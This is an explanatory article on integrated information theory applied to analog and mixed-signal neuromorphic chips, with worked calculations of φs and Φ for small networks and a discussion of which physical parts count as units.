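# Integrated Information in Analog and Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware

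## The claim about brain-like hardware and where it comes from

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. It proposes that a conscious experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects that a physical system has within itself. Neuromorphic hardware is electronics whose design is based on nervous systems. Engineers have built it since the late 1980s to save power, process signals from sensors and speed up models of the brain. Proponents of IIT expect an ordinary computer to have almost no consciousness, even if it simulates a whole human brain without error, but some have suggested neuromorphic hardware as a possible way to build a conscious machine.

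A neuroscientist can run the same network of a few hundred model neurons on both kinds of machine, either by simulating it on a laptop or by loading it onto BrainScaleS, a European system in which each model neuron has its own electronic circuit. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (Indiveri and Liu, 2015) describes the aim of BrainScaleS as reproducing the results of standard computers as faithfully as possible. If it succeeded completely, the same neurons would fire in the same order on both machines, and anyone who thinks of the mind as a kind of computation would have to treat the two alike. Under IIT the verdicts may differ, because the theory applies to the physical machine and not to the network running on it. That difference has not been established. In November 2025, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, by Marshall,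 Findlay and colleagues including Tononi, still listed the analysis of a neuromorphic computer as future work.

### Simulating a neuron and building one

Neurons in the brain signal to each other mainly with spikes, pulses of voltage that last about a millisecond. A spiking neuron model reproduces these spikes but leaves out most of the biology. Incoming spikes push a voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting value. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires its own spike and the voltage resets. The simplest version uses a single equation between spikes, in which the voltage changes at a rate equal to the incoming current minus the leak current, divided by the capacitance of the cell membrane.

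A laptop solves that equation with arithmetic. Each neuron's voltage is a number stored in memory. The processor fetches the number, computes its value a fraction of a millisecond later, writes the result back and repeats this for the next neuron. Simulated time moves forward one step only after every neuron has been updated. The same few circuits do this work for all the neurons, and a moment later they may be used for something unrelated, such as drawing a web page. Engineers call this design, in which the processor and memory are separate, the von Neumann architecture.

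An engineer can also build a circuit that follows the equation. If current flows into a capacitor on a chip and the charge has a path to leak away, the voltage across the capacitor follows the equation, because that is how capacitors and resistors behave. The circuit doesn't fetch or store numbers, and it has no time steps. Some circuits resemble neurons more closely. Transistors that carry only very small currents have an exponential relation between voltage and current, and Indiveri and Liu point out that the sodium and potassium channels in a real neuron's membrane show a similar one. A handful of such transistors, sometimes just one, can therefore do a job that takes many more in a digital design. However, these circuits are slow and imprecise, and no two are manufactured quite the same. Neurogrid, a Stanford system, uses them despite these drawbacks. The designers of BrainScaleS chose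 larger currents for precision, and as a result its neurons run a thousand to ten thousand times faster than biological ones.

In analog circuits, voltages and currents vary continuously. Digital circuits recognise only two levels, which stand for 0 and 1. BrainScaleS and Neurogrid are mixed-signal systems. Their neurons and synapses are analog, but spikes and settings travel digitally, so a good deal of an "analog" brain chip is ordinary digital circuitry. When an analog neuron fires, the chip typically turns the spike into a small digital packet that identifies the neuron, and sends the packet over wiring that many neurons share.

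Neuromorphic hardware need not contain analog neurons. SpiNNaker, a machine from Manchester, was designed to have 57,600 chips with 18 conventional processor cores on each, enough to simulate up to a billion neurons. Each core would handle roughly a thousand neurons, storing each one as a set of numbers and updating them in turn. Minitaur, a smaller digital design, spreads 65,536 neurons over 32 cores. IBM's TrueNorth differs much more from a conventional computer because it distributes its memory among 4,096 small cores, but its neurons are also digital, and a global clock advances them in one-millisecond steps. If brain-like hardware gains anything special from physics that behaves like a neuron, it would be found in the analog and mixed-signal systems: BrainScaleS, Neurogrid, the DYNAP chips from Zurich, and networks of memristors, which are circuit elements whose conductance depends on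 the voltage or current they have experienced.

### Causal power, and why a program has none

IIT starts from experience and works toward what a physical system must be like to have it. The theory holds that each experience is one specific whole that exists for whoever has it, and that a system can match this description only if it has causal power over itself. Koch, Tononi's long-time collaborator, explains causal power in Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024) with a billiard ball, which makes a difference to the world by moving when another ball hits it. Under IIT, the parts of a conscious system must make such differences to one another, so that the system's present state constrains what it can do next and what it can have done before. They must also do so as a whole. If cutting the system in two would lose nothing, it was already two systems. Integrated information is a measure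 of what the least damaging cut destroys, and the formulas for calculating it have changed from one version of the theory to the next.

*Can Machines Be Conscious?* (Koch and Tononi, 2008) uses a digital camera to show why wholeness matters in IIT. Its idealised sensor has one million photodiodes, each either on or off. The sensor therefore has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, more than enough to represent every frame of every film ever made. But each photodiode responds only to its own patch of light and doesn't affect its neighbours, so each would work just as before if the sensor were cut into a million pieces. IIT therefore treats the sensor as a million tiny separate things rather than a single large one.

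Causal power also includes what a part would do if things were otherwise. Tononi and Koch illustrate this with silent neurons in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014). A neuron that does not fire still contributes to experience, because it could have fired and its silence rules out some pasts and futures. If a drug prevents the same neuron from firing, it no longer contributes, although its state is the same. Spike records are therefore not enough to determine whether a laptop and a chip are equivalent under IIT, because two machines with identical records may still differ in what would have happened if someone had changed a part.

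On this account, a program adds no causal power to that of the transistors. Running it consists of transistors switching each other in a certain order, which the program describes. Koch often points out that a simulated rainstorm does not wet the inside of the computer, and that a simulated black hole does not swallow the astrophysicist running the simulation. These comparisons illustrate the position more than they argue for it, because a computer that simulates addition does add. IIT's supporters and functionalists, who hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, disagree about whether experience is more like the storm or the addition.

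The computer itself is still real, and in the 2014 paper Tononi and Koch say that one should analyse its transistors like any other physical parts. They suspected that the machine would break up into many tiny systems, because each transistor connects to only a few others, and a later calculation on a toy computer supported this. The philosopher David Chalmers has questioned whether that settles the matter. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that IIT requires a search through every level of description for the highest value, so a computer that scores badly when described as transistors might score better at a coarser level. The same question applies to any neuromorphic chip, which one can describe as transistors or as neurons, and the answer depends on the theory's rules for what counts as a unit.

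### How the claim grew

The founders of the theory did not always make hardware the condition for machine consciousness. In their 2008 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Koch and Tononi wrote that machines could eventually be conscious, and named two ways to build one that was: copy the mammalian brain, or start from a simplified brain-like design and evolve it. The article does not mention neuromorphic chips. They doubted that brain simulation would succeed soon, but for practical reasons. Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons and roughly 6,000 synapses of a roundworm by 1986, yet more than twenty years later nobody had a working model of how the worm's nervous system functions. Koch and Tononi also proposed a behavioural test, in which a machine is shown a picture, such as a film still of a liquor-store robbery, and asked what is going on. A machine that did as well as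 people on any picture would be considered as conscious as people are. AI models now routinely describe pictures like that one. Koch no longer accepts tests of this kind, and told *Nautilus* that under IIT there is no Turing test for consciousness, because one has to examine the chip.

By 2014 the hardware had become central, though Tononi and Koch make their remark about neuromorphic machines in an endnote to *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, which appeared in a Royal Society journal the following year. Having dismissed software on digital computers, they add that they see no reason why a neuromorphic model of the human brain, realised in hardware and independent of such software, could not one day approximate our level of consciousness. This is a cautious claim, because they say only that nothing rules it out, and only for a future model of the entire human brain.

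Koch's later versions of the claim are bolder. The abstract of his MIT lecture, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* (2018), ends: "Building human-level consciousness requires neuromorphic computer architectures." In the lecture itself he said more generally that consciousness must be built into the causal structure of a system, and his example of an artificial structure that might be conscious was brain tissue grown in a dish. A year later, in an interview with the technology news site GeekWire, he allowed that computers with brain-like wiring could reopen the question and named TrueNorth, although its neurons are digital. In 2024 he told Nautilus that a machine in the image of the human brain, perhaps built with neuromorphic engineering or quantum computers, can reach human-level consciousness. He repeated his complaint that a transistor in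 present computers connects to only two or three others.

These sentences vary in what they claim. The word "requires" makes neuromorphic design a necessary condition, so a chip could meet it and still fail to be conscious for other reasons. Koch's remark in Nautilus comes closer to treating the design as sufficient, but he is describing a machine built in the brain's image, and no existing chip fits that description. In an endnote to Tononi and Boly (2025), *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi states the underlying condition without naming any technology: a machine of non-organic parts could support consciousness if its substrate is maximally irreducible and each of its units is too. Marshall and colleagues, who write about neuromorphic systems in general, say only that these may provide richer substrates for integrated information. They leave open the possibility that a neuromorphic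 computer could break up into many small systems, as the digital one did. None of these writers says that an existing chip is conscious.

Writers outside integrated information theory have started to drop the claim's qualifications. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for judging whether AI systems are conscious, describes physical causal integration as more likely in neuromorphic hardware, on the grounds that spiking chips have no central clock, each artificial neuron runs on its own continuous timeline, and memory and processing sit together. This is a fair description of analog neurons, but not of all neuromorphic hardware. TrueNorth has a global clock, and SpiNNaker's cores keep the processor and memory hierarchy of a conventional computer.

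### Properties that could make the difference

What IIT implies for a chip depends on four features of its construction. The most obvious is whether each neuron has its own physical unit. One can set a dedicated neuron circuit to a state and observe the effects, whereas a simulated neuron on a laptop or a SpiNNaker core gets its causal power from a processor that also runs all the other neurons.

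The feedback must be physical too. Under IIT, strictly one-way networks have no integrated information, even when they give the same outputs as a network with loops, so a loop in the network diagram matters only if effects travel around it in the hardware. How they travel is a separate question. Marshall and colleagues are hopeful about neuromorphic machines because, in their view, these lack the central bottlenecks through which everything in a von Neumann computer must pass. A direct wire or a shared current between two neurons fits that description, but the digital packets on common wiring that most mixed-signal chips rely on fit it less well.

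Noise is the least intuitive of the four. In the current form of the theory, a system must have more than one possible next state, and Tononi and Boly conclude that this rules out full determinism. Digital designers try to ensure that a circuit in a given state always moves to the same next state. Analog circuits unavoidably have thermal and other electrical noise. They also have fixed manufacturing irregularities, but these make one neuron differ from its neighbour without making either less predictable.

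## How integrated information is calculated

The fourth version of the theory, IIT 4.0, quantifies causal power. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that experience exists and from five further properties that they hold to be true of every experience. They restate each as a requirement, called a postulate, on the physical system that has the experience. Each postulate leads to a step in the calculation.

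| Postulate | What the system must do | Step in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Its units affect something and something affects them | Build the table of transition probabilities |
| Intrinsicality | It has causes and effects within itself | Average over everything outside it |
| Information | It specifies one particular cause state and effect state | Find those two states |
| Integration | It specifies them as a whole | Cut the system and measure the loss, φs |
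| Exclusion | It has a definite border | Compare overlapping sets of units |
| Composition | Its subsets have causes and effects too, and these overlap | Add up the resulting structure, Φ |

Albantakis and colleagues call the step from experience to postulates an inference to a good explanation. This inference isn't a proof, and someone who rejects it has no reason to treat the resulting numbers as measures of consciousness. The calculation is well defined whether or not one accepts the inference, and a network of two neurons is small enough to work through by hand.

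### From a network to a table

Neurons A and B can each be on or off. At every time step, each neuron copies the other's previous state. Each copy is correct with probability p > 1/2, and the two neurons' errors are independent. Both neurons are currently on.

To build the transition probability matrix (TPM), an experimenter sets the pair to each of its four states in turn, lets it run for one step, and records how often each next state follows. With p = 0.9 the result is:

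| Set to | Next: both off | Next: only A on | Next: only B on | Next: both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Only A on | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Only B on | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Both on | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The experimenter has to set the states, not just observe them. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, give the example of two units that both take their input from a third. Their states are correlated, so each carries statistical information about the other, but setting one has no effect on the other. A recording alone would therefore suggest a causal link that doesn't exist. Intervention also fills in rows for states that the network rarely or never reaches when left alone, and those rows count as much as the rest.

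The entry for "both on" staying "both on" is 0.9 × 0.9, because the two copies succeed or fail separately. IIT requires the units of every network to be conditionally independent given the previous state, so that the probability of a whole next state is the product of the probabilities for the single units. If one burst of noise always spoiled both copies together, each neuron would still be on 90% of the time, but both would also be on 90% of the time, and multiplying the separate probabilities would wrongly give 81%. Under IIT, units may be correlated only because of the state they were in one step earlier. Albantakis and colleagues treat conditional independence as part of what it means to be a physical unit, which one must be able to observe and manipulate independently of the others.

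This restriction matters for analog electronics. Two circuits on a shared wire can affect each other well within one time step, and a disturbance in the power supply can reach both, so a table with steps that are too long would break the rule. The calculation also needs a finite number of states and discrete time steps, which continuous voltages don't provide by themselves. The analyst must therefore first settle the size and time step of the units, for which the theory has separate rules.

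The next step removes the influence of everything outside the candidate system. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) gives the supply of oxygenated blood and the state of sensory relay cells as likely background conditions for the conscious part of the brain. If the candidate is a set of neuron circuits on a chip, the chip's power supply and the rest of its circuitry would play the same role. For effects, the calculation uses the current state of the outside units. For causes, it needs their previous state, which is not specified, so it averages over all the possibilities, weighting each by how well it fits the current state of all the units, inside and outside the candidate. It does this separately for each unit in the candidate and then multiplies the results, so that a shared outside input is not counted as a connection inside the candidate. The earlier *System Integrated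 Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) held the outside units in their current state for both causes and effects. The two-neuron network has nothing outside it, so this step leaves its table unchanged.

### The state the system specifies

A system's current state makes some next states more likely than they would otherwise be. IIT picks out one of these as the effect state that the system specifies:

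s′ₑ = the state x with the largest value of P(x | s) × log₂[P(x | s) / P(x)]

Here s is the current state and x is any possible next state. P(x | s) is the table entry for going from s to x. P(x) is the average of the column for x, with every starting state weighted equally, and represents chance. The logarithm measures how far the current state raises the probability of x above chance. The factor in front of it gives more weight to next states that are likely in absolute terms. Albantakis and colleagues call the product intrinsic information and give it in "ibits", which are bits weighted by a probability. As a system grows, the two factors tend to change in opposite directions. Each state becomes very improbable by chance, so the logarithm can be larger, but unreliable units spread the probability over more states, which makes the first factor smaller.

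In the example, every column averages 0.25. For "both on", the formula gives 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.25), or about 1.37 ibits. The other three next states have probabilities below 0.25, so their values are negative. The pair therefore specifies "both on" as its effect.

The cause a system specifies is the previous state x that best accounts for its present state s, which is the x with the largest value of P(x came before s) × log₂[P(s | x) / P(s)]. The first probability comes from Bayes' rule, assuming all previous states were equally likely to begin with. For the two neurons, the cause is again "both on", with the same 1.37 ibits. This specified cause may differ from what actually happened, because the system's real history usually includes outside influences.

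### Cutting the connections

Two neurons that had no effect on each other could also have high intrinsic information if each copied its own last state. To test whether the pair works as a whole, the calculation cuts connections and measures how much this disrupts the pair's behavior. A cut replaces the signal with noise, so the receiving neuron behaves as if the sender were equally likely to be on or off.

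With the connection from B to A cut, the probability that A comes on is ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. B still copies A, so it comes on with probability p. The probability of "both on" was p² and is now p/2, a fall from 0.81 to 0.45. IIT calls the loss on this side the integrated effect information for the partition θ (a particular way of cutting):

φₑ(θ) = P(s′ₑ | s) × log₂[P(s′ₑ | s) / Pᶿ(s′ₑ | s)]

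Pᶿ is the same probability after the cut. If a cut makes the specified state more likely, the loss is set to zero. For the two neurons, the formula gives p² × log₂[p² / (p/2)] = p² log₂(2p), or about 0.69 ibits at p = 0.9. The integrated cause information φ꜀(θ) has the same form, with the backward probability in front and the ratio P(s | s′꜀) / Pᶿ(s | s′꜀) in the logarithm, where s′꜀ is the specified cause state. Its value here is also about 0.69 ibits. φs(θ) is the smaller of the two values, because a system has to have both causes and effects within itself.

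This 0.69 is the loss from one particular cut and not yet the pair's φs. The calculation has to try every directed partition, meaning every way of dividing the units into two or more parts and cutting the inputs of each part, its outputs, or both. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, solves a family of networks that includes this one and lists three distinct cuts for the pair. (For eight neurons he counts 510,313.) At p = 0.9 they compare as follows:

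| Connections cut | Probability of "both on" | Loss in ibits | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A to B | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.25 | 1.37 | 0.69 |

The last column is there because the theory does not simply choose the cut with the smallest loss. It divides each loss by the largest loss that the same cut could cause in any network of that size, and Marshall and colleagues proved that this maximum equals the number of possible connections the cut severs. In symbols:

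θ′ = the partition with the smallest value of φs(θ) / N(θ), and φs = φs(θ′)

N(θ) is the number of possible connections cut, including any that the network lacks. Dividing by N(θ) serves only to choose the minimum partition, θ′, and φs is the full loss, without that division.

For the two neurons, all three cuts tie. The theory breaks ties by choosing the partition with the largest full loss, so the minimum partition cuts both connections, and φs = 2p² log₂(2p), or about 1.37 ibits. Stopping at the single cut is an easy mistake that gives half the correct value. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) revises the theory by adding a further limit, which reduces φs for this pair to about 0.30 ibits.

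Without the division, the search would tend to split off single units, since cutting few connections usually loses little information. Dividing lets the search find where a network is weakly joined, which Marshall and colleagues call fault lines. They calculated φs for three networks of four noisy units. The networks differed only in the strength of their connections. In the network with no fault line, φs was 0.34 ibits, or 48% of the network's intrinsic information. It was 0.15 ibits, or 21%, in a network of two strongly connected pairs with weak links between them, and 0.06 ibits, or 10%, when three units were strongly connected and the fourth was weakly attached. Every unit in each network was connected to all the others, so a wiring diagram that left out connection strengths would look the same for all three.

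Reliability matters more as loops get longer. Albantakis and colleagues remark that adding units to a ring in which each unit copies the one before it would not change the ring's φs, but this is exactly true only if the copying is perfect. For a ring of n units, Tanabe derives a loss of 2pⁿ log₂(2p) before the revision's extra limit is applied. At p = 0.9, this loss is 1.37 ibits for two units, 0.90 for six and 0.59 for ten.

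### When influence runs one way

Now suppose the network never had a connection from B to A. A comes on at random, and B copies it as before. The current state still matters, because B is more likely to come on if A is on. The probability of going from "both on" to "both on" is p/2.

One of the partitions cuts all connections from B to A. There are none, so the probability is p/2 both before and after the cut. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, and no other partition can give a lower value. The pair's φs is therefore zero, however reliably B copies A.

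This result depends on the cuts having a direction. A cut that severed both directions would also destroy the working connection from A to B. The probability would fall from p/2 to ¼, a loss of 0.38 ibits at p = 0.9, and the pair would look integrated. Marshall and colleagues argue that this loss should not count, because each unit in a system must affect the rest as well as respond to it, and B cannot help specify the state of A.

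By the same reasoning, φs is zero in a network of any size unless the network is strongly connected, meaning that every unit can be reached from every other by following the arrows. A single return connection is enough to raise φs above zero, but if that connection is weak, the minimum partition will cut it and φs will be small.

Tanabe shows that observing a network from outside reveals little about its integrated information. He compares two networks of three copying neurons, all of them on. In one, the neurons form a ring. In the other, two neurons copy each other and the third copies itself. From this state, every possible next state has the same probability in both networks. With p = 0.75, the ring has a φs of 0.49 ibits. The other network as a whole has zero because nothing passes between the pair and the third neuron, though the pair alone has 0.66 ibits.

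### Which sets of units count

Most networks contain many overlapping sets of units with positive φs, and under the exclusion postulate they cannot all be entities. The set with the highest φs is called a complex, and every other set that shares a unit with it is excluded. The search is then repeated among the remaining units.

Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three interacting units. All three together have a φs of 0.13 ibits, but two of them have 0.17 without the third, so that pair is the complex. The third unit becomes part of its background, although it is connected to both. In the two-neuron network, neither neuron has a connection to itself, so each has zero φs alone and the pair is the complex.

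A larger example by Marshall and colleagues shows how a border can form. A loop of strong connections joins five of its eight units, and all eight have at least weak connections to one another. φs stays low as the first four units of the loop are added to the candidate one at a time, because a cut can always isolate the newest unit without touching a strong connection. It rises to 0.12 when the fifth unit closes the loop, and falls again if any of the other three joins. The network divides into three complexes: the group of five, a pair with a φs of 0.06, and a single unit with a strong connection to itself and a φs of 0.49.

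For a chip, this step would determine whether the neuron circuits form one entity or many. The candidates must include small groups of neurons as well as sets that combine neurons with the circuits that carry their spikes. A positive φs for the whole array would not show that the array is a single entity, because some part of it might have a higher φs.

### From φs to Φ

The next step after finding a complex is to determine what each subset of its units, from single units to the whole, specifies about the past and future of other subsets. A subset contributes a distinction if it has both a cause and an effect that no cut can reduce to what separate parts do, and if both agree with the states the whole system specifies. The distinction's own integrated information, φd, is the smaller of its values for cause and effect.

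Distinctions are related when their causes or effects include the same units in the same states. To measure a relation, the theory spreads each distinction's φd evenly over the units in its cause and effect, adds up the shares that fall on the overlap, and takes the smallest total among the distinctions involved. This is φr. Structure integrated information is the sum of everything:

Φ = sum of all φd + sum of all φr

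The calculation for the two neurons can again be done by hand. Because A is on, the probability that B comes on rises from ½ to p, which gives p log₂(2p), or 0.76 ibits. The most likely cause of A's state is that B was on, and this has the same value. A therefore contributes one distinction, with B as both cause and effect, and B contributes another, with A as both. A and B together add no third distinction, because separating A's effect on B from B's effect on A loses nothing. The two distinctions don't overlap, since one concerns only B and the other only A. But the cause and effect within each distinction coincide, and the theory counts this as a relation of the distinction to itself, worth another 0.76 ibits. The two distinctions and their two self-relations add up to 4p log₂(2p), so Φ is about 3.05 ibits.

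φs and Φ answer different questions. φs decides whether a set of units is one thing, and where its border lies. Φ is IIT's measure of how much consciousness that thing has, and only a complex has a Φ in this sense. The two can diverge widely. Albantakis and colleagues compare several networks of six units. A one-way ring is a complex with a respectable φs of 1.74 ibits, but only its single units specify distinctions, few relations hold between them, and its Φ is 7.65. A densely connected lattice of six units with different connection patterns is also a complex. It has 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and its Φ is 11,452.

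Φ can grow this fast because n units have 2ⁿ − 1 subsets that might specify a distinction, and any combination of distinctions might be related. φs has no such built-in growth, and a higher φs does not mean more consciousness. In the eight-unit network, the lone unit has four times the φs of the group of five, but it can specify only one distinction.

Claims that neuromorphic hardware might "score high" are therefore ambiguous unless they specify the measure. A chip whose neurons formed one large ring could qualify as a single complex and still have very little Φ. A claim that a chip could approach human consciousness has to be about Φ, which is relevant only if φs reaches a maximum over a large set of the chip's units.

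### Silent units and disabled units

The two-neuron network also gives a numerical example of the difference between a silent neuron, which IIT counts, and a disabled one, which it doesn't. If A and B are both off instead of on, p² becomes the probability that both stay off, the later steps are the same, and φs is still 1.37 ibits.

If someone clamps B in the off position, B stops responding to A and an experimenter cannot switch it on, so φs drops to zero.

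Albantakis and colleagues ran the same comparison on a network of five units. With the fifth unit on, all five form a complex with 23 distinctions and a Φ of 22.26 ibits. Turning the unit off lowers Φ somewhat and changes some of the distinctions, but there are still 23. Fixing it in the off state shrinks the complex to four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35. On a neuromorphic chip, a neuron circuit that is powered and ready to respond would count even if it stayed silent throughout a run, but one disabled by the chip's settings would not.

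## Which physical parts count as units

The calculation for two neurons began with units already chosen, but an engineer can choose the units on a chip in several ways. The same patch of silicon can be described as thousands of transistors that switch within nanoseconds, a few dozen neuron circuits that spike over much longer times, or two populations whose average activity rises and falls. Each description has its own transition table and usually its own value of φs.

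Under IIT's exclusion postulate, only the description at the grain with the highest φs counts. Albantakis and colleagues list possible grains for the brain that run from whole regions through neurons and molecules down to quarks, with time steps from minutes to microseconds. Under IIT, determining whether a chip consists of transistors or of neurons therefore requires comparing φs across grains.

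### Averaging parts and hiding them

One way to make a larger unit is to average over similar parts, which IIT researchers call coarse-graining. The larger unit's state depends only on how many of its parts are on, not which ones. *Emergence (coarse-graining and blackboxing)*, a documentation page for the IIT software PyPhi, gives an example with two pairs of noisy units. Each unit comes on by accident 30% of the time, but always comes on if both members of the other pair were on one step earlier. If each pair is treated as a single unit that is on only when both members are on, accidental activations fall to 9%, because two accidents must coincide (0.3 × 0.3), while the reliable response stays reliable. Integrated information rises from 0.11 to 0.60. Some groupings are not allowed. For example, PyPhi rejects grouping three of the four units together and leaving the fourth alone, because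 the resulting table violates conditional independence.

These figures come from the third version of the theory, which used a single quantity, Φ, for what is now divided between φs and Φ. They can be compared with one another but not with values of φs.

Averaging suits parts that all do the same job, but a neuron's parts have different functions, which an average would blur. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016) describes a neuron made of synapses, which receive input, a cell body, which combines it, and an axon hillock, which sends out the spike. Black-boxing takes the state of the output part, here the hillock at the end of the time step, as the state of the whole neuron and hides everything else. The hidden parts must still contribute to the output, and no part may belong to two boxes. The paper notes that electronic systems, like biological ones,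 typically have such specialised parts. An analog neuron has a similar structure, in which synapse circuits feed a capacitor, and another circuit compares the capacitor's voltage with a threshold and emits the spike.

Black-boxing can increase Φ even when there is no noise to remove. In one example, three XOR gates each turn on if exactly one of their two inputs was on, and every signal between gates passes through a relay that delays it by one step. A relay's state on its own does not constrain the next gate, because the gate's response still depends on its other input. Hiding the relays inside boxes and analyzing the system two steps at a time raises Φ from 0.25 to 1.875, because pairs of gates then jointly constrain the third, and any cut damages all of these joint constraints at once.

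Larger grains do not always have higher Φ. The same researchers analysed 55 NOR gates, a basic type of digital gate, in five interconnected groups of eleven. Φ was 0.453 for the single gates and fell to 0.080 when they combined the gates into 20 boxes that act as AND and OR gates over two time steps. It rose to 2.333 for five boxes, each of which takes a majority vote over four steps. Most other groupings gave zero, many because no single time step let every element affect the others. An analog chip with fast transistors, slower neurons and varied delays could likewise have several peaks in Φ at different grains, with values near zero between them.

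### A unit must hold together by itself

If parts can be grouped freely, one can cheat by declaring two unrelated parts to be a unit and then building an integrated system out of such units. The theory's first safeguard was to make its cuts between the smallest parts, even when this split a larger unit. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) still uses this method. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) reject it because a system that exists as a set of larger units should be cut only between those units. They instead test each unit by assessing its parts as a small system, which must have a φs above zero and higher than that of any system one could build from a subset of those parts, at the same time step or a faster one. They call such a set of parts "maximally irreducible within".

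One example of the rule uses a square of four noisy parts in which horizontal neighbours influence each other strongly. The proposed units are the vertical pairs. With no vertical connections, a pair has a φs of zero, while each part alone has 0.024, so the pair is not a valid unit. A weak vertical connection raises the pair's φs to 0.005, which is still less than either part has alone. Only a strong connection, which raises a neighbour's chance of turning on by 25 percentage points, makes the pair a valid unit.

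The unit does not need a higher φs than the sets that contain or overlap it. If it had one, it would itself be a complex and could not be part of a larger one. Mayner and colleagues keep the requirement in their revision of φs.

Three examples in *Intrinsic units* show that larger grains can still win under the stricter rule:

| Network | Highest φs without macro units | φs with macro units |
|---|---|---|
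| Two parts, combined into one unit | 0.005 | 0.788 |
| Four parts, averaged into two units | 0.044 | 1.004 |
| Eight parts, black-boxed into two units over two time steps | 0.135 | 1.118 |

Each part of the two-part network comes on with probability 0.95 if both were on, and with probability 0.05 or 0.06 otherwise. Both are now off, and switching on just one would change almost nothing, so φs is tiny. Treated as one unit that is on only when both parts are, the pair stays off 99.7% of the time when off and stays on about 90% of the time when on. It therefore retains its last state fairly reliably, which accounts for the 0.788.

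In the eight-part network, each half that will become a unit has a φs of 0.030 as a set of parts, while a different set of four parts, two from each half, has a φs of 0.135. The halves still qualify because no smaller set within either of them has a higher φs. A neuron circuit could therefore count as a unit even with a low φs, but its φs would have to be higher than that of any smaller set of its parts.

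In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to how such comparisons assign probabilities. He was responding to earlier work by Erik Hoel, Tononi and colleagues, but *Intrinsic units* still uses the procedure he criticises. In the two-part network, three of the four detailed states count as "off", so if each detailed state were set equally often, the larger unit would be off three times out of four. Marshall and colleagues instead set the larger unit on and off equally often. Aaronson thinks the probabilities at the larger grain should follow from those at the smaller one. With probabilities assigned his way, the same formulas give about 0.36 ibits instead of 0.788. That is still far above 0.005, but if the values were closer, the choice of probabilities could change which is higher. Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) acknowledges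 criticism of the same assumption in his original measure of causation.

### Parts that lie between units

Over one of the smallest time steps, a signal can only travel directly from one part to the next. Over several steps, it can leave one unit, pass through a background part outside the system and arrive at another unit. A background part that relays signals this way carries some of the system's causal power, unlike a power supply, so the theory needs a rule for what to attribute that power to.

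Marshall and colleagues assign each background part to at most one unit of a complex, in whatever way gives the complex the highest φs. The part then responds normally to its own unit and to other parts assigned to that unit, while noise replaces its inputs from everywhere else. If the part is unassigned, noise replaces all its inputs. A part inside one unit also cannot act as a relay for another unit. These rules are meant to avoid counting one part's causal power twice. Separate complexes may share a background part.

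The paper does not discuss electronics, but the consequence for chips follows fairly directly. An amplifier on a wire leaving one neuron circuit can count as part of that neuron. A latch that handles packets from a thousand neurons can count as part of only one of them, and the calculation treats the other 999 neurons' traffic through the latch as noise.

### An analog neuron and a software neuron

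*Intrinsic units* does not test its rule on a neuron circuit either, so what follows is inference. The simplest analog neuron has a capacitor, a leak, a circuit that detects when the capacitor's voltage crosses a threshold, and a switch that then empties the capacitor. The voltage drives the detector, the detector drives the switch, and the switch changes the voltage. These parts form a physical loop, so they meet the condition that every unit in a system can reach every other. The leak is not another unit, because its current depends only on the present voltage and it has no state that an experimenter could set separately. The analysis treats it as part of how the capacitor's voltage affects its own later value.

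Forming a loop is not enough, because one part of the loop may have higher integrated information on its own. The obvious candidate is the capacitor, which holds its charge and so affects its own future state. A crude model with two on/off parts illustrates the comparison. One part is the capacitor, which is either charged or empty, and the other combines the detector and the switch, and copies the capacitor's previous state with 90% reliability.

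Suppose first that a strong input current fills the capacitor within one time step unless the reset is on, again with 90% reliability. The capacitor's state is then the opposite of the reset's state one step earlier. The circuit works like the earlier pair of copying neurons, except that one of the two copies is inverted, so its φs is also 1.37 ibits in every state. Neither part has any φs alone, and the circuit passes.

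Without input current, the capacitor keeps its state 90% of the time unless the reset empties it. In a resting neuron, the capacitor is empty and the reset is off. Cutting the connection from the reset to the capacitor then makes no difference, because the reset could only empty a capacitor that is already empty. The whole circuit therefore has a φs of zero, while the capacitor alone has about 0.22 ibits, so the circuit fails. During a spike, when the capacitor is charged and the reset is on, the circuit again has 1.37 ibits and passes.

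A real circuit has many more than two voltage levels, and a fuller model might remove this difference between rest and spiking. But the crude model shows that a circuit with a feedback loop on its diagram may not be a unit. It also adds a condition to IIT's treatment of silent neurons, which is that they contribute only if their circuits qualify as units while silent. Longer time steps would not rule out the capacitor as a rival, because the test also includes subsets at shorter time steps.

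A software neuron has a more basic problem, which is that its parts don't affect one another directly. Its voltage is a number stored across, for example, 32 memory cells, and between updates each cell only holds its own bit. The cells are like the unconnected vertical pairs in the square of four parts, where the set has no φs even though each part has some. Only the processor connects them. Adding the processor to the neuron, as a part or as background, may create a loop, but the processor also updates every other neuron on the machine. Under the rule against sharing, at most one of a thousand software neurons in the same complex could include it. Researchers have also looked for macro units directly in a toy computer, which is better evidence than this abstract argument.

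The rule separates the two machines, but less sharply than the terms "real" and "simulated" neurons suggest. The analog circuit is eligible to be a unit because its parts act on one another without a shared intermediary. Whether it is one depends on its state, its input and the numbers.

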